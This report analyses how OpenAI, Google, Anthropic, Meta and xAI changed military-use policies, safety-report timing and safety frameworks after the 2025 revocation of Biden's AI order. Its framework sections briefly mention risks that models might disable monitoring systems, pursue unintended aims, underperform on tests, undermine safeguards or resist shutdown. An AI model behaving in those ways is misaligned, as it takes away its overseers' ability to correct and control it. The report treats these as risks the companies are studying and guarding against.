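OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had relaxed their limits on military use before Google did, and before the revocation. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, while continuing to prohibit the development of weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic introduced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on designing weapons and on domestic surveillance. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use of its Llama models until 4 November 2024, the day before the election, when the company announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use them.

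In these cases the new wording led to new conduct. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, and in December OpenAI agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones.

Three of the four reversals came while companies still faced the threat of federal regulation, though it was already receding by late 2024. Google's reversal stands out mainly because it came last. The threat could not have done much to keep the bans in place, because neither the White House commitments nor the Biden order asked companies to refuse military customers. Government demand for AI and companies' fear of losing that business to rivals explain all four reversals, even without the order's revocation.

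### OpenAI's mission without "safely"

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the description of its mission in the annual return that American non-profits file with the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, OpenAI had previously described its mission as building general AI that "safely benefits humanity". Its return for 2024 described the mission as ensuring that such AI "benefits all of humanity".

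OpenAI could complete its 2024 tax return only after the year ended, so it probably filed the new wording after the revocation. But the wording was much older. OpenAI's 2018 charter already gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The company may just have brought its tax return into line with its charter. Critics can reasonably ask why it did not keep "safely". Still, a mission statement does not set out any tests or protections, and OpenAI could drop the word without changing any, so the change is very weak evidence about its safeguards.

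### Bias pledges and national-security pledges

Companies could also have removed pledges to please the new administration, rather than because the threat of regulation had receded. In that case, the removed pledges should concern subjects the administration disliked, while pledges on subjects it cared about should remain. Pledges on bias were the obvious candidates for removal. Biden's order had told NIST to advise companies on finding and correcting flaws such as bias in their models. The Trump order that replaced it called for AI "free from ideological bias" and did not mention discrimination, as People of Color in Tech noted. Several technology companies had also removed language about diversity and inclusion from their websites.

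| Subject | What happened to the pledges | What is known about practice |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Anthropic removed and restored its pledge; Google dropped its separate principle on unfair bias | Anthropic still described research on discrimination in July 2026 |
| Sharing information about risks | Anthropic removed and restored its pledge | Anthropic still described sharing in July 2026 |
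| AI-generated sexual abuse images | Anthropic's pledges stayed | Anthropic added new tools to detect abuse images |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic kept its thresholds | Testing continued, partly to comply with state law |
| Weapons and surveillance | Google dropped its ban | No public evidence of a project it would once have refused |

There is little evidence that companies singled out pledges on bias, the subject Trump disliked, for removal. Anthropic removed a whole set of commitments, which covered tests for biological and cyber risks as well as research on bias. Google replaced the seven headings in its 2018 principles with three very general ones, dropping the headings on privacy and scientific excellence as well as the one on unfair bias.

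Anthropic adapted to the new administration mostly by adding material to its website. In August 2025 it mentioned its work for the Trump White House's Pledge to America's Youth, a programme to teach young people about AI, on the same page as its promises to Biden. By July 2026 it was listing research on political even-handedness next to its research on discrimination. Between those dates, David Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to complaints about "woke" AI, as reported in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

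Pledges on weapons of mass destruction survived, and they suited an administration that had told CAISI to prioritize biosecurity and chemical weapons. But their survival is weak evidence of White House influence, because Anthropic had other reasons to keep them. Its safety framework had already included a threshold for such weapons under Biden, and in Seoul the company had repeated its promise to manage severe risks. By the end of 2025 it also had a legal reason. That December it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, to comply with SB 53, a Californian AI safety law.

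Anthropic openly defied the administration on military use. It sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute, covered in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, went to court, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. Holding to these two limits harmed Anthropic far more than leaving some old pledges on its website would have, which makes it less likely that it deleted those pledges in 2025 out of fear of the administration.

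## Gemini 2.5 Pro and late safety reports

Outsiders can check whether a company publishes its safety reports on time by comparing a model's release date with its model card's date. The best-known delay after the revocation involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 but did not fully document until late June.

### How Google documented the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the release "experimental", but anyone could use the model for free, and TIME reported that within days Google had extended it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google said the model beat rivals on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The newsletter Transformer noted that week that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety", and called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory".

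On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained the delay to the news site TechCrunch, saying that Google used experimental releases to collect feedback from a limited rollout and would publish the card when the model was ready for its production launch.

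The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when Google began calling the model a "preview". It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations, and concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers", but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro with the date 27 June, 94 days after the release.

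Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who thought that Google either had not finished testing the model before releasing it or was holding back the results until a wider release. Releasing the model before testing was finished would be a failure of conduct, while holding back the results would only be a failure of disclosure. Google's account fits the second explanation, as does its treatment of an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which has no card in the list, only a note that Google released it as an experimental model. Google appears to withhold cards for experimental models as a matter of policy.

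Google also told Fortune that it would publish its more complete safety report once per model family. Bankston worried that this would leave out versions adapted for uses such as coding, which can behave very differently from the original model. Anthropic narrowed its promise in a similar way that year.

### Whether Google broke its promises

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that critics accused Google of breaking the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the G7's code of conduct. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate". The White House pledge almost certainly covered the model, since Google was advertising it as better than its rivals. But neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for the report, so on a literal reading Google kept its promise even though it published late. That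 reading defeats much of the purpose of the pledge, because people used the model for three weeks without any published information about its risks.

Google's distinction between a preview and a final release would be more convincing if few people had been able to use the preview. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to everyone from the first day, and the risk of misuse depends on who can use a model, whatever its developer calls the release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a more limited preview by OpenAI, which at the US government's request first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", then opened it to the public on 9 July 2026.

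The campaign group PauseAI made a more precise accusation in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, citing two of the promises made in Seoul. The first is that companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of this promise, which is hard to prove because "as appropriate" leaves the choice largely to the company. The strongest part of the case against Google concerns the second promise, that companies will explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google could have complied just by stating that no government had taken part, but it did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model.

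On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties repeated the accusation in an open letter published by PauseAI's British branch. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

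Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had checked the model. But it told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to make the model public, although they may have influenced the final version. In this answer, Google also provided, five months late, some of the information it had promised in Seoul.

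The signatories could not compel Google to act. TIME noted that the British government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI in order to align more closely with the Trump administration. The American retreat may therefore have reduced pressure from Britain, one of the two governments to which Google had made its promises in Seoul. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies' apparent violations but had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

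### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI had already published a late report that February. According to TIME, it released the safety report for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, 22 days after launching the tool. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously before release. It first offered Deep Research only to subscribers paying $200 a month and published the report as it opened the tool to cheaper plans, so like Google, it treated the wider release as the one that needed documentation.

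In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and declined to publish a safety report. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. It released those models that same week, with a report. Yet OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a report. The scope of the White House pledge is ambiguous, and GPT-4.1 needed a report under it only if "current industry frontier" meant the frontier of July 2023.

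xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. The company had never signed the White House commitments, but in Seoul it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments, as Nolan (2025) points out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and questioned whether xAI had done its tests properly. After the release, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

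xAI eventually published a card dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. It may have gone online later than that, because TIME still described the report as missing on 29 August.

### Delays before and after the revocation

The table covers 24 releases. Each lag runs from the day the public or paying customers could first use the model, even as a preview, to the date of the first safety report.

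| Release | Company | Released | First safety report | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 15 February 2024 | 15 February 2024 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 4 March 2024 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 | 0 |
| Grok 2 | xAI | 13 August 2024 | None | – |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
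| **Revocation** | | **20 January 2025** | | |
| Deep Research | OpenAI | Early February 2025 | Late February 2025 | 22 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | None | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 24 February 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 0 |
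| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 or later | 42 or more |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
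| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |

Before the revocation, two of the six releases had no safety report on release day. Between the revocation and the end of July 2025, five out of ten had none. Since then, only Grok 4.5 has launched without one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered its launch on 8 July 2026, and xAI, which by then traded as SpaceXAI, dated the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days later. Google put the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) online a few hours before the model and had to take it down.

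The apparent temporary dip in same-day reporting after the revocation depends on which releases are counted. Deep Research is a tool built on one of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI did not regard GPT-4.1 as a frontier model. Without those two, three of eight releases in the months after the revocation lacked a report on release day, a slightly higher share than the two of six before it. Excluding xAI as well leaves one of five without a same-day report before the revocation, one of six in the following months and none of six since.

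The longest known delay in the table occurred under Biden. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, signed the Seoul commitments eight days later and published the model's safety report in August. At launch, it had only summarised its tests, stating that none of the risks it tracked rated above "medium". Biden's executive order was then in force and the Commerce Department was working on its reporting rule, so the threat of federal regulation did not ensure a timely report. When Fortune and TIME covered Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, they compared it with other 2025 releases and did not mention GPT-4o's delay, so a reader could easily have concluded that late reports were new.

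Google may have been late before the revocation too. It first released Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, and its list dates the model's card 15 April 2025. The list does not distinguish between first publication and later updates, so Google may have published an earlier version. If it did not, the delay was about four months. If the period of receding regulatory pressure is counted from the election instead of the revocation, this possible delay falls within it, but no release in the table changes period.

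xAI changed in the opposite direction from the one the threat explanation predicts. It published no safety report for Grok 2 in August 2024, three months after signing the Seoul commitments and with Biden still in office. It began to publish them in 2025, when the federal government was promising not to regulate.

Companies had thus been publishing safety reports late well before critics noticed in the spring of 2025. The revocation may have briefly made the delays worse, but it did not cause a lasting decline in punctuality at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI. The table lists no Meta release after Llama 4, so the improvement may not extend to Meta.

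A report published on time can still lack detail. Meta published its Llama 4 card on the day of release, but Kahn and Nolan found it similar in length and detail to Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed recent documentation from all five companies and found major differences in scope and depth, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 report had the most extensive safety evaluations. xAI wrote in the Grok 4.5 card that the document's primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities, although the company also reported tests on virology, hacking and attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

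Reports have also become more informative about outside testing, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute among the evaluators, which Google would not do in April 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received access to OpenAI's next flagship three weeks before release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found that an early variant, tested with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a corrected variant before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute had no such chance to influence the first public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

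### Faster releases, criticism and legal deadlines

Nolan and Kahn's sources mostly blamed competition for the delays of early 2025. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that the pressure on companies to be first had grown, and Bankston thought companies were releasing models too quickly. A company can gain a few weeks on its rivals by releasing a model before its safety report is ready. But if speed alone caused late reports, they should have become more common in 2026, when companies released models even faster. Google's list includes model cards for four successive versions of Gemini Flash, dated between May and early September 2026, and one for Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October.

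Companies can also publish first and correct later. Anthropic released a card of more than 300 pages with Claude Fable 5, then revised it two days later. According to the changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the revision corrected several figures and updated the description of one set of safeguards, whose behaviour the company had changed since launch. A company gives up much less by writing a report on time than by delaying a release, which may be why reporting recovered under strong competition.

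Press criticism probably helped in Google's case. The company published its first card a week after Nolan and Kahn's article and added the 17-page document within two weeks of Bankston's complaint that the card was "meager". Google had already promised on 2 April to publish a report, so the criticism may only have led it to publish sooner and in more detail. xAI produced its first card some weeks after critics attacked the release of Grok 4. OpenAI did not document GPT-4.1 despite criticism, perhaps because it could argue that it had never promised to.

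Federal pressure can't explain the recovery, because punctual reports became the rule from August 2025, weeks after the White House published its AI Action Plan and ten months before Executive Order 14409. Pressure from other governments is a more plausible cause. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 at the end of September, Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, and the law took effect in January 2026. Google published a model card on the day it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August, one day before the European duties began, and xAI did the same for Grok 4 Fast on 19 September. Both did so before the governor signed SB 53, so European law is the more likely influence.

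The legal explanation fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well. Anthropic published every card in the table on the day of release, including those from before either law applied, and OpenAI did so for most of its models. The laws may have made it harder for both companies to delay reports or stop using outside testers. Anthropic describes its use of external evaluators for Fable 5 as part of the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53.

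xAI may respond more to legal deadlines than to its voluntary promises. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. In SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company gives 12 August 2026 both as the day it put Grok 4.6 on the European market and as the day it updated the summary to cover that model. Only a month earlier, it had released Grok 4.5 without a model card. But updating a summary for a modified version of an existing model is much less work than writing a new safety report, so the difference may have had little to do with the law.

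## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their safety frameworks

A company that loosens its safety framework can test for fewer dangers than before and still publish its safety reports on time. Google DeepMind revised its framework on 4 February 2025 and OpenAI revised its own on 15 April, both within three months of the revocation. OpenAI weakened more promises than it strengthened. Google DeepMind mainly extended its framework to cover new risks, but it also softened its promise to pause.

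### OpenAI's framework of December 2023

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023, seven weeks after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It covered four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or improve itself without human help. For each risk, OpenAI defined four levels from "low" to "critical" and scored a model both with and without its protections. It would release a model only if the score with protections was "medium" or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was "high" or lower.

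OpenAI also promised to fine-tune models (train them further) for particular kinds of misuse and test them to find out the worst an attacker could do with them. It would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Independent auditors would check the results, and governments would continue to get access to models for testing.

OpenAI wrote that the framework was also "one more way" in which it was meeting its voluntary commitments of July 2023. The company was going further than it had promised the White House, but it wanted credit in Washington for doing so. The 2025 version does not mention the White House commitments. This omission supports the threat explanation only slightly, since it is a single missing sentence.

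### The changes of April 2025

OpenAI's new release rule differs from the old one mainly in how the company decides that a model's protections are good enough. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". But the 2023 rule also allowed OpenAI to release a model with dangerous abilities if protections brought its score down to "medium", so the new rule was less permissive than it sounded. OpenAI used to check the protections by running the same tests again on the protected model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each safeguard and judges whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI called the old method flawed, with some justification,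 because a model can refuse every question in a test and still help someone who knows how to trick it. However, outsiders will find the group's judgement harder to check than a score. In both versions, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. In 2023 it had described the critical level of this risk as a model able to convince "almost anyone" to act against their natural interest. In 2025 it argued that persuasion needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would instead ban the use of its products for political campaigning and investigate misuse after release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake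 because models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, thought the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. The EU still intended to regulate OpenAI but was moving in the same direction. Some members of the European Parliament were complaining at the time that its draft code of practice had made tests for disinformation risks voluntary.

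OpenAI also raised the level of autonomy at which it would have to stop development. In 2023, a model counted as critical if it could do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding a way to halve the computing power needed for training. In 2025, a model counted as critical only if it was a superhuman researcher or could speed up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. In the document's list of changes, OpenAI mentioned that it had made self-improvement a separate category but not that it had raised the threshold.

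The same list leaves out the weakening of the testing promises. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he said he was happy overall that it had updated a document it was not strictly required to have. OpenAI still promised to test versions of a model that rarely refuse dangerous requests, and to consider fine-tuning when it plans to release a model's weights, but it no longer committed to training and testing a version for each kind of misuse. The list describes the new approach only as "more detail". It also doesn't mention that OpenAI had dropped its promise to test after every doubling of computing power, or that it would now arrange outside evaluation only if it judged that a model needed it. OpenAI presented the list as only a selection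 of key changes.

OpenAI dropped its promise of government access for testing from the 2025 text of its safety framework, but it still gave CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026.

### The competitor clause

The most disputed addition was a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with high or critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards against the same risk. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

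Such a clause is defensible because OpenAI protects few people by withholding instructions for making a weapon if anyone can already download a model that gives good ones. But the requirement to remain more protective than the rival would let OpenAI remove most of its safeguards if the rival had almost none. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the risk has increased.

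Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as proof that "competitive pressure" governs the company's decisions. OpenAI had anticipated the objection and wrote that it would stay more protective than its rival to avoid a race to the bottom. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

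### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "High"

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also added promises. One was that a model rated High for cybersecurity would have protections against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, before OpenAI's own staff used it on a large scale. A model that is good at hacking might otherwise disable the systems meant to monitor it. GPT-5.3-Codex, released within a year, was the first model to receive that rating, as chief executive Sam Altman announced on release day in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). OpenAI released it without the full set of misalignment protections.

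In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. OpenAI had meant to require the protections only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Calvin in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

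The framework's wording favours the critics. Its table lists risks and required safeguards in separate columns, and long-range autonomy appears in the description of the risk but not as a condition in the safeguards column. OpenAI has a better defence in an appendix, which allows it to meet the requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. The appendix lists a test of long-range autonomy as possible evidence, but OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of this kind. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, and on its experts' judgement. It monitored how staff used the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate protection.

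The results in the system card do not settle how autonomous the model was. CAISI found that it kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, and Mowshowitz argued that it should likewise have assumed the model was capable of long-range autonomy until it could rule that out.

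California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher, which is trivial for OpenAI. Mowshowitz also worried that the law penalises a company for making good commitments and admitting that it had not met them. A company can avoid that penalty by promising less in the document the law enforces. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework for internal practices, including some that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI designates the new document as its official framework under the Californian law, so it may no longer be legally bound by promises that appear only in the older one.

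Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 experts again questioned whether OpenAI had the misalignment protections in place for internal use. By August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to its website. All four are based on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds protections. The first version came out four days before Google signed the Seoul commitments. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024).

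Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework 15 days after the revocation, in the week before the Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks. The deadline is a more obvious reason for the date. According to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), Google added procedures for deceptive alignment, the risk that a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

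Google also weakened its pause language in this version. In 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take extra steps, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from becoming dangerous without protection. Under the February 2025 version, Google's response "may" include a pause. The 2024 wording was not a firm promise to stop either, since it already allowed an alternative to pausing. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, still counted Google among the eight of twelve developers with conditions for halting development. That count does not distinguish between frameworks that require a pause and those that only allow one.

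In September 2025, Google DeepMind released the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which added a critical level for "harmful manipulation", a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour so much that it could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the addition to its own research on how generative AI manipulates people. It also planned for models that might interfere with attempts to modify them or shut them down, which was the headline of Axios' report, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). It extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

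Google started tracking manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Federal regulatory pressure had receded for both companies, so that change cannot explain both decisions. OpenAI had judged the risk unsuitable for this kind of testing, while Google had come to think it could define and measure the risk.

Google released version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, it was the only one of the four versions that Google published without a press release. It still covers manipulation and misalignment, Google's main additions of the previous year.

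### Whether Deep Think needed new tests

Two months before that update, Google faced a dispute about what its framework required. On 12 February 2026 it released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap comes from the extra reasoning time. But Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and it published none with the upgrade.

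Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out "additional safety evaluations". A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, the card was seven days late, even though Google published it on the model's official release date.

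Google's second answer suggests that it failed at disclosure rather than testing, but nobody outside the company can confirm that. In the two disputes of February 2026, neither company claimed a right to ignore its framework. OpenAI argued that its safeguard did not apply to the model, and Google argued at first that its old tests were enough. A company that had stopped caring about its framework would have had little reason to make such arguments, although SB 53 had also given OpenAI a legal reason to make them.

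### The changes and the reasons for them

| Company and date | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Competitor clause | Weaker | Rivals may release dangerous models without comparable safeguards |
| | Persuasion no longer tracked | Weaker | It needs wider solutions and falls outside "severe harm" |
| | Nuclear and radiological risks moved to a research list | Weaker | Full study requires classified information |
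| | Self-replication moved to the research list | Weaker | The threat is not yet well enough understood |
| | Higher bar for critical self-improvement | Weaker | None given |
| | No promise to test versions fine-tuned for misuse, or after each doubling of computing power | Weaker | None given |
| | Outside audits optional; no promise of government access | Weaker | None given |
| | Yearly safety drills given lower priority | Weaker | Continuous red-teaming is more durable |
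| | "Low" and "medium" levels removed | Neutral | They had played no practical role |
| | Safeguards judged one by one | Neutral | Repeating tests on protected models was a flawed method |
| | Detailed safeguards, with a report on each set | Stronger | More capable models need protections planned in advance |
| | Misalignment protections for internal use | Stronger | A model might get around OpenAI's monitoring |
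| | Research on models that underperform in tests or undermine safeguards | Stronger | Such abilities could defeat other protections |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Misalignment protections limited to models with long-range autonomy | Weaker | The earlier wording was ambiguous |
| Google, February 2025 | Deceptive alignment added | Stronger | A model might deliberately undermine human control |
| | Pause becomes optional | Weaker | None given |
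| Google, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added | Stronger | Google's research on manipulation |
| | Resistance to shutdown added | Stronger | Future models might interfere with their operators |
| | Reviews extended to internal use | Stronger | Internal use can be dangerous in itself |

Neither company gave the federal retreat as a reason for these changes. OpenAI attributed its rewrite to more capable models, more frequent releases, a growing number of developers, and greater experience. It mentioned governments only on particular points. It said that it was supporting state legislation in Florida and California on labelling the origin of AI-generated content, as part of the wider solution to persuasion risks, and that it would consult US national security officials about nuclear risks. The companies' silence about the retreat is weak evidence that it played no part, since a company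 that relaxed a safeguard because it no longer feared regulation would be unlikely to say so.

The competitor clause is better evidence because OpenAI had to specify what would trigger it, which is another developer's release, regardless of government action. OpenAI also had a new reason to think about rivals. On 20 January 2025, the day Biden's order was revoked, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best public model. No American regulation would have forced DeepSeek to adopt OpenAI's safeguards, so OpenAI might have wanted a competitor clause even if the order had survived.

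Losing the threat of federal regulation could still have mattered indirectly, if OpenAI no longer expected a federal law to bind its American rivals too. If so, OpenAI should have needed the clause less as new laws took effect. It kept the clause when SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but that law requires each company to follow its own framework, however weak, so it did not assure OpenAI that its rivals' safeguards would be comparable.

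## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from stronger safeguards to a dropped pause commitment

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, two months after signing the White House commitments and a month before Biden issued Executive Order 14110. It has revised the policy eight times since. In May 2025, while the Trump administration was undoing Biden's AI policy, Anthropic followed the framework by applying more demanding safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Nine months later, it dropped the framework's central promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

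The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First thresholds, safeguards and pause commitment |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A general case for safety instead of fixed tests; full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
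| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider covered by the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Public goals, regular risk reports and conditional delays instead of the pause commitment |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; explicit freedom to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for Anthropic's trustees to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
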